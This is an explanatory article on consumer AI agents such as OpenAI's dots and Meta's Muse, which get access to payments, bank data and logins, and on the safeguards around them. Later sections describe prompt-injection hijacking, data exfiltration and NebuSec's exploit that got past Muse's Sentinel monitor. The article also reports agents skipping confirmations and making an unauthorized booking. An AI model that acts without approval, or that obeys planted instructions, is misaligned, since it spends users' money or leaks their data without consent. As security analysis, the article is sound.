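# Giving AI agents access to payments, bank accounts and social media at mass-consumer scale: the safety questions

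## What has been released, and how many people can use it?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, an app or a payment method. In 2026 the companies behind the most widely used AI systems began offering agents to consumers and connecting them to things like bank records, passwords and payment cards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, includes agents it calls "dots" in its paid plans. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, offers a free one called Muse. Google has Gemini Spark, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a trial product called Claude Duet. How much could go wrong depends on what each product can access and how many people have it, both of which are easy to overstate.

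### What separates an agent from a chatbot

A language model takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot shows that text to the user and waits for a reply. An agent adds software that can act on the text. When the model writes an instruction in an agreed format, such as to open a page, search the inbox for receipts or click the button marked "Pay", the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next instruction. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or reaches an approval step, where it must stop until the user confirms an action.

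*Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) uses email to illustrate the difference between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot can help someone draft a reply, while an agent can, at least in theory, read a colleague's message, work out what its user would want to say, and send the answer.

The 2026 products also keep working while their users are away. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe dots as "always-on agents" that make progress between conversations, each on its own cloud computer, which stays on when the user's laptop is shut. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a user asking a dot to watch the household internet bill. The dot could then flag a price rise and look for a better deal. People may notice mistakes later than they would with a chatbot, whose answers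 they read during the conversation. If a dot compares broadband contracts overnight, its user finds out what it did the next morning, mostly from the dot's own report.

An agent gets much of what it knows about its user through connectors, which are authorised links to outside services such as email, a calendar or a bank. Dots could draw on more than 4,000 apps this way at launch, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). The outside service limits what each connector can do, and within those limits the user's ChatGPT settings determine when the model can use it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* distinguishes reading information from taking an action, and says that changing the ChatGPT settings does not change what the outside service has granted.

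Since 27 October 2026, people on every ChatGPT plan, including the free one, have been able to use a connector to link their iCloud mail and calendar, without needing a dot. ChatGPT can then search the inbox and update calendar events. "ChatGPT has access to my email" could therefore mean anything from a chatbot that looks up a receipt on request to an agent that checks the inbox all day.

### Levels of access, from seeing to spending

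Read-only access, the weakest level, lets an agent see an account's data but not move money or change anything. OpenAI began offering it for bank data on 15 May 2026, in a preview for subscribers to Pro, ChatGPT's most expensive personal tier. The link runs through Plaid, a company that connects bank accounts to other firms' apps, and according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026), it covers more than 12,000 financial institutions. Quartz (2026) reported that ChatGPT can analyse balances, transactions, investments and debts but cannot see full account numbers. According to OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT*, the feature cannot pay bills, make trades, change retirement contributions, open or close accounts, or file taxes.

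Read-only access prevents an agent from emptying an account through the link, but other risks remain. In The Record's *Experts warn of privacy risks*, Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, called view-only access "meaningfully safer" than an agent that can move money, but warned that anyone who takes over a ChatGPT account may see its owner's balances, debts and spending in one place. Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, added that such data reveals a person's habits, vulnerabilities and relationships. Neither risk depends on the model doing anything wrong.

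The next level up is a payment token with an approval step. A payment token is a substitute card number issued for a purchase, so that the agent and the shop never see the real one. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, works this way. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reported that a user needs a US-issued card from one of those three networks and approves each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. At this level an agent can spend the user's money, but only on purchases the user has individually approved. It can do so without seeing the user's bank balance, which read-only access would reveal.

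Credential sharing goes further by giving an agent the user's own username and password, so that it logs in as the user. OpenAI added a version of this to dots on 2 December. Keverenge wrote in the report on that day's release that, with permission, a dot can fill in website logins saved in ChatGPT's own password manager or in 1Password, a separate password manager. A password manager may be able to hide the password from the model, but once the agent has logged in, most websites will treat it as the account's owner and let it change a delivery address or message a seller.

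OpenAI's help page lists things that Finances cannot do, but those limits apply only to Finances and its own data connections. People might say they had "connected their bank" whether they linked it through Plaid or let an agent sign in to the bank's website. Linking through Plaid shares statements, while letting an agent sign in also allows it to transfer money unless OpenAI or the bank blocks this, because ordinary passwords do not limit access to reading.

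Agents can control a whole computer in two ways, which differ considerably in risk. Dots and Muse mostly work on machines that belong to the company. Ortutay reports that Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), which holds both the agent and its user's data, and that it can open a browser there and fill in forms. Such an agent can reach only what its user has connected, uploaded or signed in to, although that could add up to quite a lot over a few months.

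The other form is control of the user's own computer, which already holds years of files and open sessions. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes three settings for this in ChatGPT's desktop app. By default, ChatGPT can read and edit files in its own workspace and must ask for wider access. Under auto-review, the AI itself reviews those requests. Under full access, it can edit any file on the computer and run commands over the network without approval. OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that this "significantly increases the risk of data loss, leaks, or unexpected behavior."

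Since 28 October, some US Pro subscribers have been able to text their dot, and it can text them. This lets them talk to the agent but does not give it control of their phones. According to OpenAI's release notes, neither the dot nor the company gains access to the user's other text conversations.

Standing permission is advance approval for an agent to act within set limits, such as an amount, a category or a period, without asking each time. It belongs at the top of the scale, but it can be combined with any of the other levels, because they describe what an agent can reach and it describes how often a person gets a chance to say no. Standing permission to read a bank balance every morning is fairly low-risk. If an agent has standing permission to spend $300 a month on groceries, a person may not see a bad purchase until they read the card statement.

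OpenAI has not yet offered standing permission for Wallet purchases, but it intends to. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reported that the company expects users to eventually pre-approve purchases and delegate them entirely, within spending limits, product categories or time periods. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) described how OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy computing services on their own within limits that a user sets. Standing permission already exists for actions other than purchases. Someone setting up a dot defines what it can do on its own, and the full-access setting on the desktop is standing permission with hardly any limits.

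### Where each product stands

OpenAI unveiled dots at its annual developer event on 29 September 2026, alongside a new $500-a-month plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). At first, dots were available to adults on Pro, which starts at $100 a month, and on Business Premium, a plan for companies. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Wallet followed in November. OpenAI limited it to US Pro subscribers aged 18 and over, and at first dots were the only agents that could use it.

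That restriction lasted nineteen days. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to Plus, its $20-a-month plan, worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). It also opened them to Europe, where regulatory approvals had delayed them, according to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*. Ortiz and Keverenge both reported that Plus subscribers in the US got Wallet as well. The lowest subscription price for an agent that can pay therefore fell from $100 a month to $20. Users must still approve every purchase. The rollout to Plus is gradual and limited to people aged 18 and over, and dots remain unavailable on the free plan and on Go, another paid plan, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026).

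Read-only bank access has spread further down OpenAI's range of plans. By 21 September, when OpenAI added credit scores to the feature, it was available to Plus as well as Pro subscribers in the US. On 2 October, about twenty weeks after the feature reached the most expensive plan, OpenAI began extending it to US users on the Free and Go plans.

Muse has no such tiers. Meta released it on 8 September 2026 only to people in the US aged 18 and over, although the headline of Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) called it "Built for Everyone". People use it through its own app or WhatsApp, and Keverenge describes it as free for everyday jobs like watching eBay listings. According to Grush's *4 major reasons you won't catch me using Meta's Muse* (2026), it requests access to information including personal and business accounts, financial details and email addresses.

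Muse is harder than Wallet to place on the scale. Meta promotes it for shopping and booking travel, which normally end at a checkout page. An agent that fills in forms can presumably fill in a payment form if its user gives it a card number, which is closer to a shared credential than to a single-use token.

Google's Gemini Spark looks narrower. Grush places it among agent features that mostly work within Google's own services, and contrasts it with Muse's deeper control over a user's system and apps. That would put it with the connectors, though it could still reach much of the personal data of anyone who keeps their mail, calendar and documents with Google. Anthropic released Claude Duet on 21 October as a research preview (a trial release). Faisal (2026) noted in early December, in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, that neither Duet nor Muse had reached consumers in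 Europe.

The forerunners of these products did not do especially well. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in January 2025. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, came out on 17 July 2025 and took over Operator's functions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025) release notes. It could attempt shopping, and one sample request in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) was to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent, and its *ChatGPT agent* help page now directs users to a newer product, ChatGPT Work.

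Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside a ChatGPT conversation, followed on 29 September 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it used a standard from the payments company Stripe that wraps card details in an encrypted token. Axios noted that Instant Checkout struggled, and OpenAI soon turned to helping people find and compare products instead. Tokens and shopping agents therefore already existed before November 2026. Wallet added a way for an always-on agent to pay on ordinary shops' websites using the shops' existing payment systems.

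### What the user figures count

The largest figure in circulation, 1.2 billion, is the number of people who use ChatGPT each week for any purpose. It appears in OpenAI's payments announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), so it could easily be misread as the number of people with an agent that pays. With the bank-data preview, OpenAI also said that more than 200 million people a month come to ChatGPT for budgeting, investment and other financial advice. Those people had asked a chatbot about money but had not connected a bank account, which only Pro subscribers could do in May.

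Inquisitr reported that ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users by the end of September. That is about one in twelve of its weekly users, and a rough upper limit on how many people could switch on a dot through a personal plan. The true number is lower because some of those people pay for Go and others are under 18.

Well over three billion people use Meta's apps, but Meta launched Muse only for adults in the US, of whom there are around 270 million. They outnumber all of ChatGPT's paying users, and none of them needs a subscription. By eligibility, then, Muse is the bigger release, even though dots have reached more countries. Eligibility is a loose measure, though, because people can qualify for Muse and never install it, or install it and never connect anything. Only those who connect something are exposed to most of an agent's risks.

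The group whose agent can spend through Wallet is much smaller than any of these. Its members must be adults living in the US who subscribe to Plus or Pro, hold an eligible card and have added that card to the wallet. If half of ChatGPT's paying users met every condition except the last, which is a generous assumption, that would be 50 million people, or about 4% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Most of them have had very little time to add a card, since Plus subscribers got the feature only on 2 December. Muse users who have handed over card details would raise the total somewhat, but agents can so far spend money for only a small share of the people who use these companies' products.

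The figure could grow quickly, because OpenAI can widen access without putting new hardware in people's homes. If Wallet reached the cheaper plans as quickly as Finances did, Americans on the free plan would have it by early April 2027.

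## What stops an agent from spending money its user did not approve?

The main safeguard in ChatGPT Wallet is that the card network creates a payment token only after the user approves the purchase, so the agent has nothing to pay with before then. This is stronger than training a model to ask permission, because a model that fails to ask still can't pay. The safeguard covers only purchases made through Wallet, and it depends on how carefully the user reads the approval screen.

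### One purchase through ChatGPT Wallet

Suppose a user asks a dot to buy a new water filter for their fridge. The dot finds one for $48 and adds it to a basket. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes what happens around the payment.

The user adds a card to Wallet once, beforehand. After that, they never need to paste a card number into a conversation, where the agent could read it and copy it into the wrong form. But the card is now attached to their ChatGPT account. Someone who took over the account would still have to get past the later security check to use it.

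Just before paying, the user reviews the items, the total and the selected card. They can catch a wrong quantity, an inflated price or something they never asked for. Whether they catch a subtler mistake depends on what they know. Fridge filters come in many near-identical models, and "water filter, $48" looks fine whether or not the filter fits. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) gives a similar example of shoes listed at the correct price but in the wrong size. It recommends also checking the seller and the delivery date at this stage, while the user can still change the order just by editing the basket. If the agent writes the on-screen description from its own reading of the shop's page, the screen could show the filter the user wanted while the basket holds a different one.

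The user then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. An agent can't pass that check for its user, even if a malicious web page has taken it over through prompt injection, and neither can a stranger who picks up the user's unlocked phone. The scan confirms that the right person was there, but that person may not have read the list.

The user's approval creates a record of what they authorised. The record doesn't stop a payment at the time, but it could help later if the user and the shop disagree about whether the user agreed to one filter or ten. It shows what the user approved, not what they originally asked for, so it counts against a user who asked for the right filter but approved the wrong one.

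Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reported that after the approval, the card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date. A criminal who later breaks into the shop's records finds only this substitute for the real card details. How much they could do with it depends on its restrictions. A token that works only once, at one shop, is nearly worthless after the sale. A token doesn't protect the buyer from a dishonest shop, which can take a valid payment for a filter and never send it.

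Finally, the charge reaches the user's real card, which keeps its protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item. A working filter that doesn't fit the user's fridge isn't defective, so the user would probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, noted that fraud checks may also flag legitimate purchases by agents, which leads to declined payments or cancelled orders.

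Wallet is therefore good at preventing card theft and unapproved purchases, but much weaker at preventing purchases that someone approved by mistake.

### How Muse pays

Muse can fill in forms, but it needs less access to card details than that suggests, because Meta has connected it to existing wallets. One is Stripe's Link. Another is Shop Pay, which works across stores that run on Shopify's software (Albu, 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*). *Meta Adds PayPal to Muse AI Assistant for Global Checkout* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a third option, PayPal, at merchants that accept it.

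Stripe says that more than a million businesses accept Link directly, and that Muse can pay them with any payment method a US customer has saved. For other businesses, Link creates a single-use virtual card, a type of payment token, for the approved purchase.

Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a procedure in which the customer first grants an agent access to their Link wallet through OAuth, the standard system behind "allow this app to connect" screens. This does not yet hand over any money. For each purchase, the agent files a "spend request" with some context about the transaction, and can receive a one-time card or a token in return. The customer approves the request on Link's website or in its app, according to a third-party summary, sysdesign-wiki's *Stripe — Giving agents the ability to pay* (2026). Keeping the approval outside the conversation helps because an agent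 can't click a button in an app it does not control. But the customer still depends on the agent for context about the purchase.

Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Wallet both require a separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. OpenAI calls Wallet the first product to combine hidden card details with a security check for every purchase. Link already hid card details and required approval in April 2026, so OpenAI mainly added the face or fingerprint scan.

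*Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up an agent by 21 October, about six weeks after launch. A quarter of them used it daily, shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. The 10 million includes people who never linked a way to pay, but it suggests that Muse has handled far more real purchases than Wallet, which did not yet exist. Meta has since launched Muse in the UK, so Faisal's statement that it had not reached consumers in Europe is out of date.

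### When the agent logs in as the customer

Credential sharing bypasses nearly all of this. The dot could buy the same filter by logging in to the user's account at a hardware shop that has their card on file and placing an order there. The card network would issue no token for the agent, and nothing would trigger Wallet's approval screen. To both the shop and the bank, the order would look like the user buying again from a shop they had used before.

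The same is true if the agent logs in to a bank. A correct password shows only that whoever typed it knows it. The bank might notice that the login came from a data centre instead of the customer's phone and ask for a second check, but it still wouldn't know whether the customer had asked for the transfer. If the second check is a code sent by text or email, an agent with access to the customer's messages might be able to read that too.

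The number of people who have added a card to Wallet therefore underestimates how many have an agent that can spend their money. Anyone whose agent can log in to a shop with a saved card also has such an agent, even if they don't think they have given it a payment method. Their main protection is the model's tendency to request approval before buying.

### What a shop can check

A shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know whether a real customer is behind it. Several schemes try to establish this with digital signatures. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one, which anyone can use to confirm who signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. The schemes differ mainly in who signs, which determines what the signature proves.

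The simplest check is Web Bot Auth, in which the company running an agent signs the agent's requests to websites. In its guidance, OpenAI asks businesses to set up their firewalls to recognise these signatures, according to Pogorelec. A shop can use a valid signature to confirm that a visitor is an OpenAI agent and not another program pretending to be one, but the signature doesn't show what the customer asked for.

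Visa built on the same method in its Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025. An approved agent signs a message for a particular shop, indicating whether it has come to browse or to pay. The signature soon expires, so a thief can't copy it and use it elsewhere. Visa's June 2026 agreement with OpenAI adds card credentials tied to a specific agent, along with agent identification and fraud monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Mastercard's equivalent, Agent Pay, also registers agents and gives them their own tokens. Both programmes let a bank see that a registered agent made a payment, which credential sharing would hide. They show that the agent has permission to use the card, but not that the customer wanted this particular filter.

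Under OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, the standard behind Instant Checkout, ChatGPT sent the shop an order and a payment token in a message signed by OpenAI. According to Crypto News Australia's *OpenAI's Next Big Bet*, the token works at one merchant, once, for a short time and up to a maximum amount. A shop that received a $48 token for the filter could not use it to charge $80. But the customer signs nothing, so the shop has to rely on OpenAI's word that they agreed. That is probably good enough as long as OpenAI's systems are working properly.

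Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had retired Instant Checkout in March, that it was prone to errors, and that few merchants had adopted it because of OpenAI's fee. Stripe still uses the protocol, in a checkout inside Facebook where a person taps "Buy now" on an advertisement and pays with details saved in their Meta wallet.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, is the only one of these schemes designed around the customer's own signature. If the customer is present, the shop first signs the basket, including the items and the price, and the customer's device then signs the same basket with a securely stored key. The signed basket, which Google calls a cart mandate, is evidence that a particular device approved that basket. It also reduces the problem of an agent misdescribing the order, because the customer signs the shop's list rather than the agent's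 summary, though the customer could still approve the wrong model number.

If the customer will be away, they instead sign an intent mandate in advance. This might authorize the agent to buy a filter for a particular fridge, for no more than $50, before Friday. The agent can then complete the purchase alone. The mandate proves what limits the customer set, and a shop or bank can easily check the price and date against them. Checking that the filter fits the fridge is harder, and the signature doesn't help. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

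A shop can accept an agent's payment without using any of this. Wallet's tokens work in ordinary checkouts, so they are much easier to introduce than a system that every shop must install. But this also means a shop can accept a payment without checking who sent the order or what the customer agreed to.

### How reliably agents ask

For anything outside the wallets, the approval step usually depends on the model stopping when it should. OpenAI tested whether Operator, its browser agent, asked for confirmation before risky actions, using 607 tasks in 20 categories, such as making purchases, sending emails and deleting calendar events. Operator asked 92% of the time on average, according to its January 2025 system card (a safety report that accompanies a release).

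Asking for confirmation 92% of the time is enough to catch many mistakes, but not to reliably prevent unapproved actions. If an agent takes ten consequential actions in a month and has an independent 8% chance of failing to ask before each one, there is a 57% chance that it will skip at least one confirmation. Over 25 actions, the chance rises to 88%, so someone who relies on an agent every day is much more likely to encounter a skipped confirmation than someone who tries it once. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since an agent may handle one familiar shop correctly every time and keep making the same mistake at another. Most skipped confirmations would also do no harm, because the user wanted the action anyway.

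Particle News reported that ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, asked for approval before irreversible actions, restricted financial and other high-risk operations, and used a "Watch Mode" for sensitive tasks. Operator's Watch Mode required the user to supervise the agent on certain websites and paused it if they stopped paying attention. It's hard to see how such supervision could work for dots, whose main attraction is that they keep going while the user is asleep or at work.

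Models have improved a great deal since Operator, and current ones probably ask for permission more reliably, but users still don't seem able to take that for granted. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (November 2026) reported that Meta employees had complained of the company's Muse agent acting without permission.

Where possible, it's better to enforce the approval outside the model. Wallet does this by withholding the token. A connector can do something similar for email. GeekRadar notes that a Muse user can let the agent read messages but not send them. Such restrictions hold even if the model misunderstands its instructions. Ordinary websites rarely offer anything comparable, because they were designed for customers who click the buttons themselves.

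An agent could score 100% on OpenAI's test by asking for approval before every action. Few people would want to use it, and those who did would soon stop reading the requests.

### Whether people read what they approve

The best data on how people handle permission requests come from coding agents, which have been asking for permission longer than shopping agents have. Anthropic found in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. In a separate post that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests.

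Neither figure proves that people had stopped paying attention. If 93% of the requests were reasonable, people were right to approve 93% of them. Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. It interpreted this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That seems like a sensible way to supervise a human programmer or a coding agent.

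A programmer can often see a coding agent going wrong, stop it and restore the previous version of a file. This kind of oversight carries over badly to shopping. Someone whose agent buys plane tickets at 3 a.m. has no chance to interrupt it. They could cancel the tickets in the morning, possibly for a fee, but the agent would already have spent the money.

Research on computer warnings gives a more direct reason to worry about attention. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at repeated security warnings. Activity in visual areas fell sharply the second time someone saw a warning and kept falling afterwards. Warnings that changed appearance held people's attention better. Vance and colleagues (2018) tested this outside the laboratory in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. Over three weeks, people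 installing phone apps became less likely to heed warnings about risky permissions, but the decline was smaller for those who saw warnings that varied.

People do heed some warnings, though. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, and Firefox users clicked through 33%. For warnings about malicious software, the figures were 23% and 7%. Firefox required more clicks to get past a certificate warning, and could remember an exception so that users didn't see the same warning again. The study could not isolate the effect of each difference, but the gap suggests that design matters a lot, and that people may respond better to warnings they see less often.

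Wallet's approval screen has some advantages over a browser warning. It shows a price, the user's own money is at stake, and it appears when people expect to make a decision. Someone buying a $600 flight will probably check the dates. The face or fingerprint scan may not make people much more attentive, because many already use one to pay for coffee. Axios reported in June that paying through OpenAI and Visa's system could feel like using Apple Pay or Shop Pay. Both companies would presumably like that, since shoppers abandon slow checkouts, but approving a payment with one glance at the phone requires very little thought.

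People are least likely to check purchases carefully when they are frequent and cheap. Someone might approve three grocery orders a week, nearly all of them fine, and learn that reading the list is a waste of time. One way to reduce this is to require approval only for unusual actions. Anthropic's study offers some support for this approach, estimating that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's developer platform were irreversible. An agent that asked only before those actions would ask rarely enough for people to notice each request. But a routine grocery order is also a payment, so someone has to decide which payments count as unusual.

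### From approving purchases to setting limits

OpenAI expects users to approve spending in advance by giving their agents standing permission. In its launch announcement, which Steele quotes, OpenAI promised "enhanced safeguards" for these purchases, including biometric checks and clear records of authorisation. A biometric check would then confirm that the right person had set the limits on that permission, but not that they had approved each purchase.

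Other companies already offer standing permission for payments. Fortune (2026) reported in July that PayBox, a wallet for agents from the cryptocurrency payments company MoonPay, lets users restrict an agent to purchases under $100 or require a notification before it buys anything. The trading platforms Robinhood and Coinbase also let people give agents money to spend. Link's approach seems to have changed within a few months. In April, according to sysdesign-wiki, Stripe said every request needed the person's review. Link now tells customers they can "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest." Muse can use Link, but Meta still requires a separate approval.

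Standing permission changes what the safeguards have to do, because the user approves a budget instead of each purchase. The token is then released once software has checked that a purchase falls within the limits, without the user having to approve it.

Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $200 a week on groceries and household goods. The agent can lose them at most $200 in a week, or $10,400 over a year if they never check. The cap works well against a sudden, large failure. If the agent tries to buy a $900 television because of a misunderstanding, a software fault or an attack, the payment doesn't go through, even if the user never notices the attempt.

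The cap does very little about small errors. Suppose the agent places two orders a week, and one order in five contains a mistake that costs $15, such as a duplicate item, a more expensive brand or an avoidable delivery charge. The average loss is $6 a week, or $312 a year. If the weekly shopping comes to about $150, these mistakes won't take it over the $200 cap.

The user might not find out for months. If they carefully check one order in ten, they will find a mistake about once every 50 orders, or every 25 weeks on average. By then the errors will have cost them around $150. Their card statement won't help much, because it usually shows only the shop's name and the total, and a grocery bill of $87 looks no more suspicious than one of $72.

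Requiring approval for each purchase would give the user two chances a week to spot such an error, but a user who has stopped reading the list would still miss it. Standing permission may therefore give up less protection than it appears to for routine shopping. It gives up more for unusual purchases, which a user asked to approve them would probably have noticed were strange. For example, an agent could order $180 of printer ink from an unfamiliar shop and stay within the budget.

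Combining several limits would help. The user could keep the $200 weekly cap and also require approval for any single purchase over $60, or for the first order from a new shop. According to The Next Web, Visa's arrangement with OpenAI anticipates controls like these, including spending caps, approval thresholds and restrictions on merchants. The ink order would need approval, while most grocery orders could go through without it if split into two or three smaller deliveries. A threshold creates an incentive to split orders, so the weekly cap would still be necessary. The $15 mistakes would need a different check, such as a monthly list of everything the agent bought, with price increases and duplicates marked. Muse's log of its actions is a start, but a list based on the shops' own receipts would be more trustworthy than one based on the agent's account.

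People will also have to choose limits that suit what they buy. A $200 cap would block the average Muse purchase, although a few expensive flights and hotel bookings may be raising that average. Anyone who wants an agent to book travel will need to set a higher limit or approve those purchases separately. Companies may raise limits too. Osmonbekov reported that Meta had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits in Muse's first week because people were spending more than either company had expected. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not say by how much, and the limits may have applied to the whole service rather than to individual users.

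Spending limits by category are the hardest to enforce. A card network can easily check the amount, the date and the identity of the shop. It generally knows what type of business is charging the card, but not what is being bought. A supermarket counts as a grocery shop whether it is selling vegetables, a television or gift cards, which a thief can use almost like cash. To enforce "groceries only", the network would need an itemised list of the goods from the shop, or would have to trust the agent to classify its own purchases.

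## Can a web page or email take over the agent?

Yes, although it has become harder over the past year. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a page or message and the model wrongly follows them. An attacker can also exploit ordinary software flaws in the browser or computer that the agent uses. Spending caps and approval steps limit what a hijacked agent can buy, but the agent may also be able to read years of its user's email and send it to a stranger.

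### Why models confuse data with instructions

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. Software around the model combines the developer's rules, the user's request, a list of available tools and the emails into one long text. The model processes all of it the same way and predicts what should come next.

Developers use special markers to show the model where the user's request starts and where an email starts, and they train it to follow instructions in the request but not in the email. Because the model learns this from examples, it usually gets it right, but not always. If an email contains a sentence worded like a request from the user, the model may act on it.

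Programmers once had a similar problem with databases. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a box meant for a surname, and a badly written website runs it. The fix is for the website to send its own command separately from the surname, so that the database never runs the surname as a command. Language models don't separate instructions from other text in this way, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025).

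Developers can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction it finds in an email, because users often want it to follow them. Someone who tells an agent to "deal with the letter from my landlord" wants it to follow the instructions in the letter. If the letter gives a new bank account for the rent, the change could be real or it could be a fraud of the kind that also fools human bookkeepers, and the wording might be identical in both cases.

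An attacker can reach an agent without breaking into anything, because the agent reads text that other people write. Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, and shops' websites are full of reviews and product descriptions written by strangers. An agent that watches eBay listings reads text all day from sellers who want it to buy from them.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, later described the "lethal trifecta" of abilities that makes it most dangerous. As the security company Sophos summarises them, the agent can access private data, process untrusted content and communicate externally. Text planted in that content can then make the agent collect the data and send it to the attacker.

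A consumer agent with email, a browser and a bank connector has all three, mostly several times over:

| Tool | Private data | Text from strangers | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Messages, receipts, login codes | Anything that arrives in the inbox | Replying and forwarding |
| Browser | Any site where the user is logged in | Reviews, listings, comments | Filling in forms, opening addresses |
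| Read-only bank connector | Balances and transactions | Descriptions on incoming payments | None |

A read-only bank connector is fairly safe by itself, because the agent has no way to pass the data on. It becomes dangerous when added to an agent that already handles email, because a stranger's message could lead the agent to look up recent transactions and include them in a reply. The limits that stop ChatGPT's Finances feature from paying bills or making trades wouldn't prevent this, since no money moves.

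Requiring approval before the agent sends an email blocks one way to leak private data. The agent can also leak data through the browser, because opening a web page reveals the requested address to the site's owner, and an agent can write private data into that address. Few people would want to approve every page their agent opens.

The trifecta describes data theft. A hijacked agent can do other damage, such as deleting messages or ordering the wrong product, without leaking any data.

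### The flaws in Muse

Meta expected attackers to fool Muse's model some of the time, so its engineers tried to contain the harm a hijacked agent could do, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). Each user's agent runs in a closed-off area of that user's own virtual machine. The passwords and access keys for connected accounts are stored outside that area, and a separate program, Sentinel, checks everything the agent sends out.

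According to *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026), Sentinel adds the real key only as a request leaves the machine. Because the agent never sees the key, it can't give it away, but it can still use the account the key opens. The design therefore protects people better against stolen logins than against an agent misusing its access.

In November, the security company NebuSec showed that an attacker could get past these protections. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reported that a hostile page opened by Muse could alter a user's conversations and stored memories and copy them to an outside server. Muse didn't ask the user to approve anything. By exploiting further flaws, NebuSec took control of the user's whole virtual machine, including the stored credentials and Sentinel itself. It did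 not get into other users' machines or the server that runs them.

Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Meta Muse* that NebuSec's page got in through a flaw in the browser that Muse uses for side jobs such as turning web pages into PDFs. The attack did not depend on persuading the model, so training it to resist prompt injection would have made no difference. Sentinel also ran on the same virtual machine as the agent, so NebuSec could get around it once it controlled the machine. NebuSec said that each of Muse's protections had worked as designed. That seems too favorable, because by Cornelißen's account Sentinel had misclassified some of the outgoing requests.

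NebuSec worked in a laboratory and reported the flaws to Meta before publishing on 20 November. NebuSec says Meta has fixed all of them, but Meta has not publicly confirmed this. The Hacker News noted that NebuSec did not say whether anyone had accessed users' data before the fixes.

In September, an outside researcher had told Meta about another flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine and the emails and files on it. Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) described an internal incident report that initially rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of Meta's five severity levels. Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse, but Reuters did not report whether Meta had also fixed the flaw. A warning can't stop an attack, though it may persuade people to connect fewer accounts, which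 would leave an attacker less to take.

On 21 September, the security researcher Patrick Wardle published a flaw in Muse's Mac app. Malicious software already running on a Mac could change a hidden setting and receive whatever the user dictated to Muse. It could then add its own instructions, or steal the token that signs in to the user's Muse account. A web page or email could not do this alone, but Wardle warned that an attacker could trick someone into running the necessary command (The Hacker News, *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant*, 2026).

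Macs normally keep one app out of another app's files, which limits what ordinary malicious software can reach, but an attacker who controls Muse can reach everything the user has let Muse access. Wardle used the stolen token to make Muse report the location of an iPhone linked to the same account, although in Wardle's tests Muse drafted messages without sending them.

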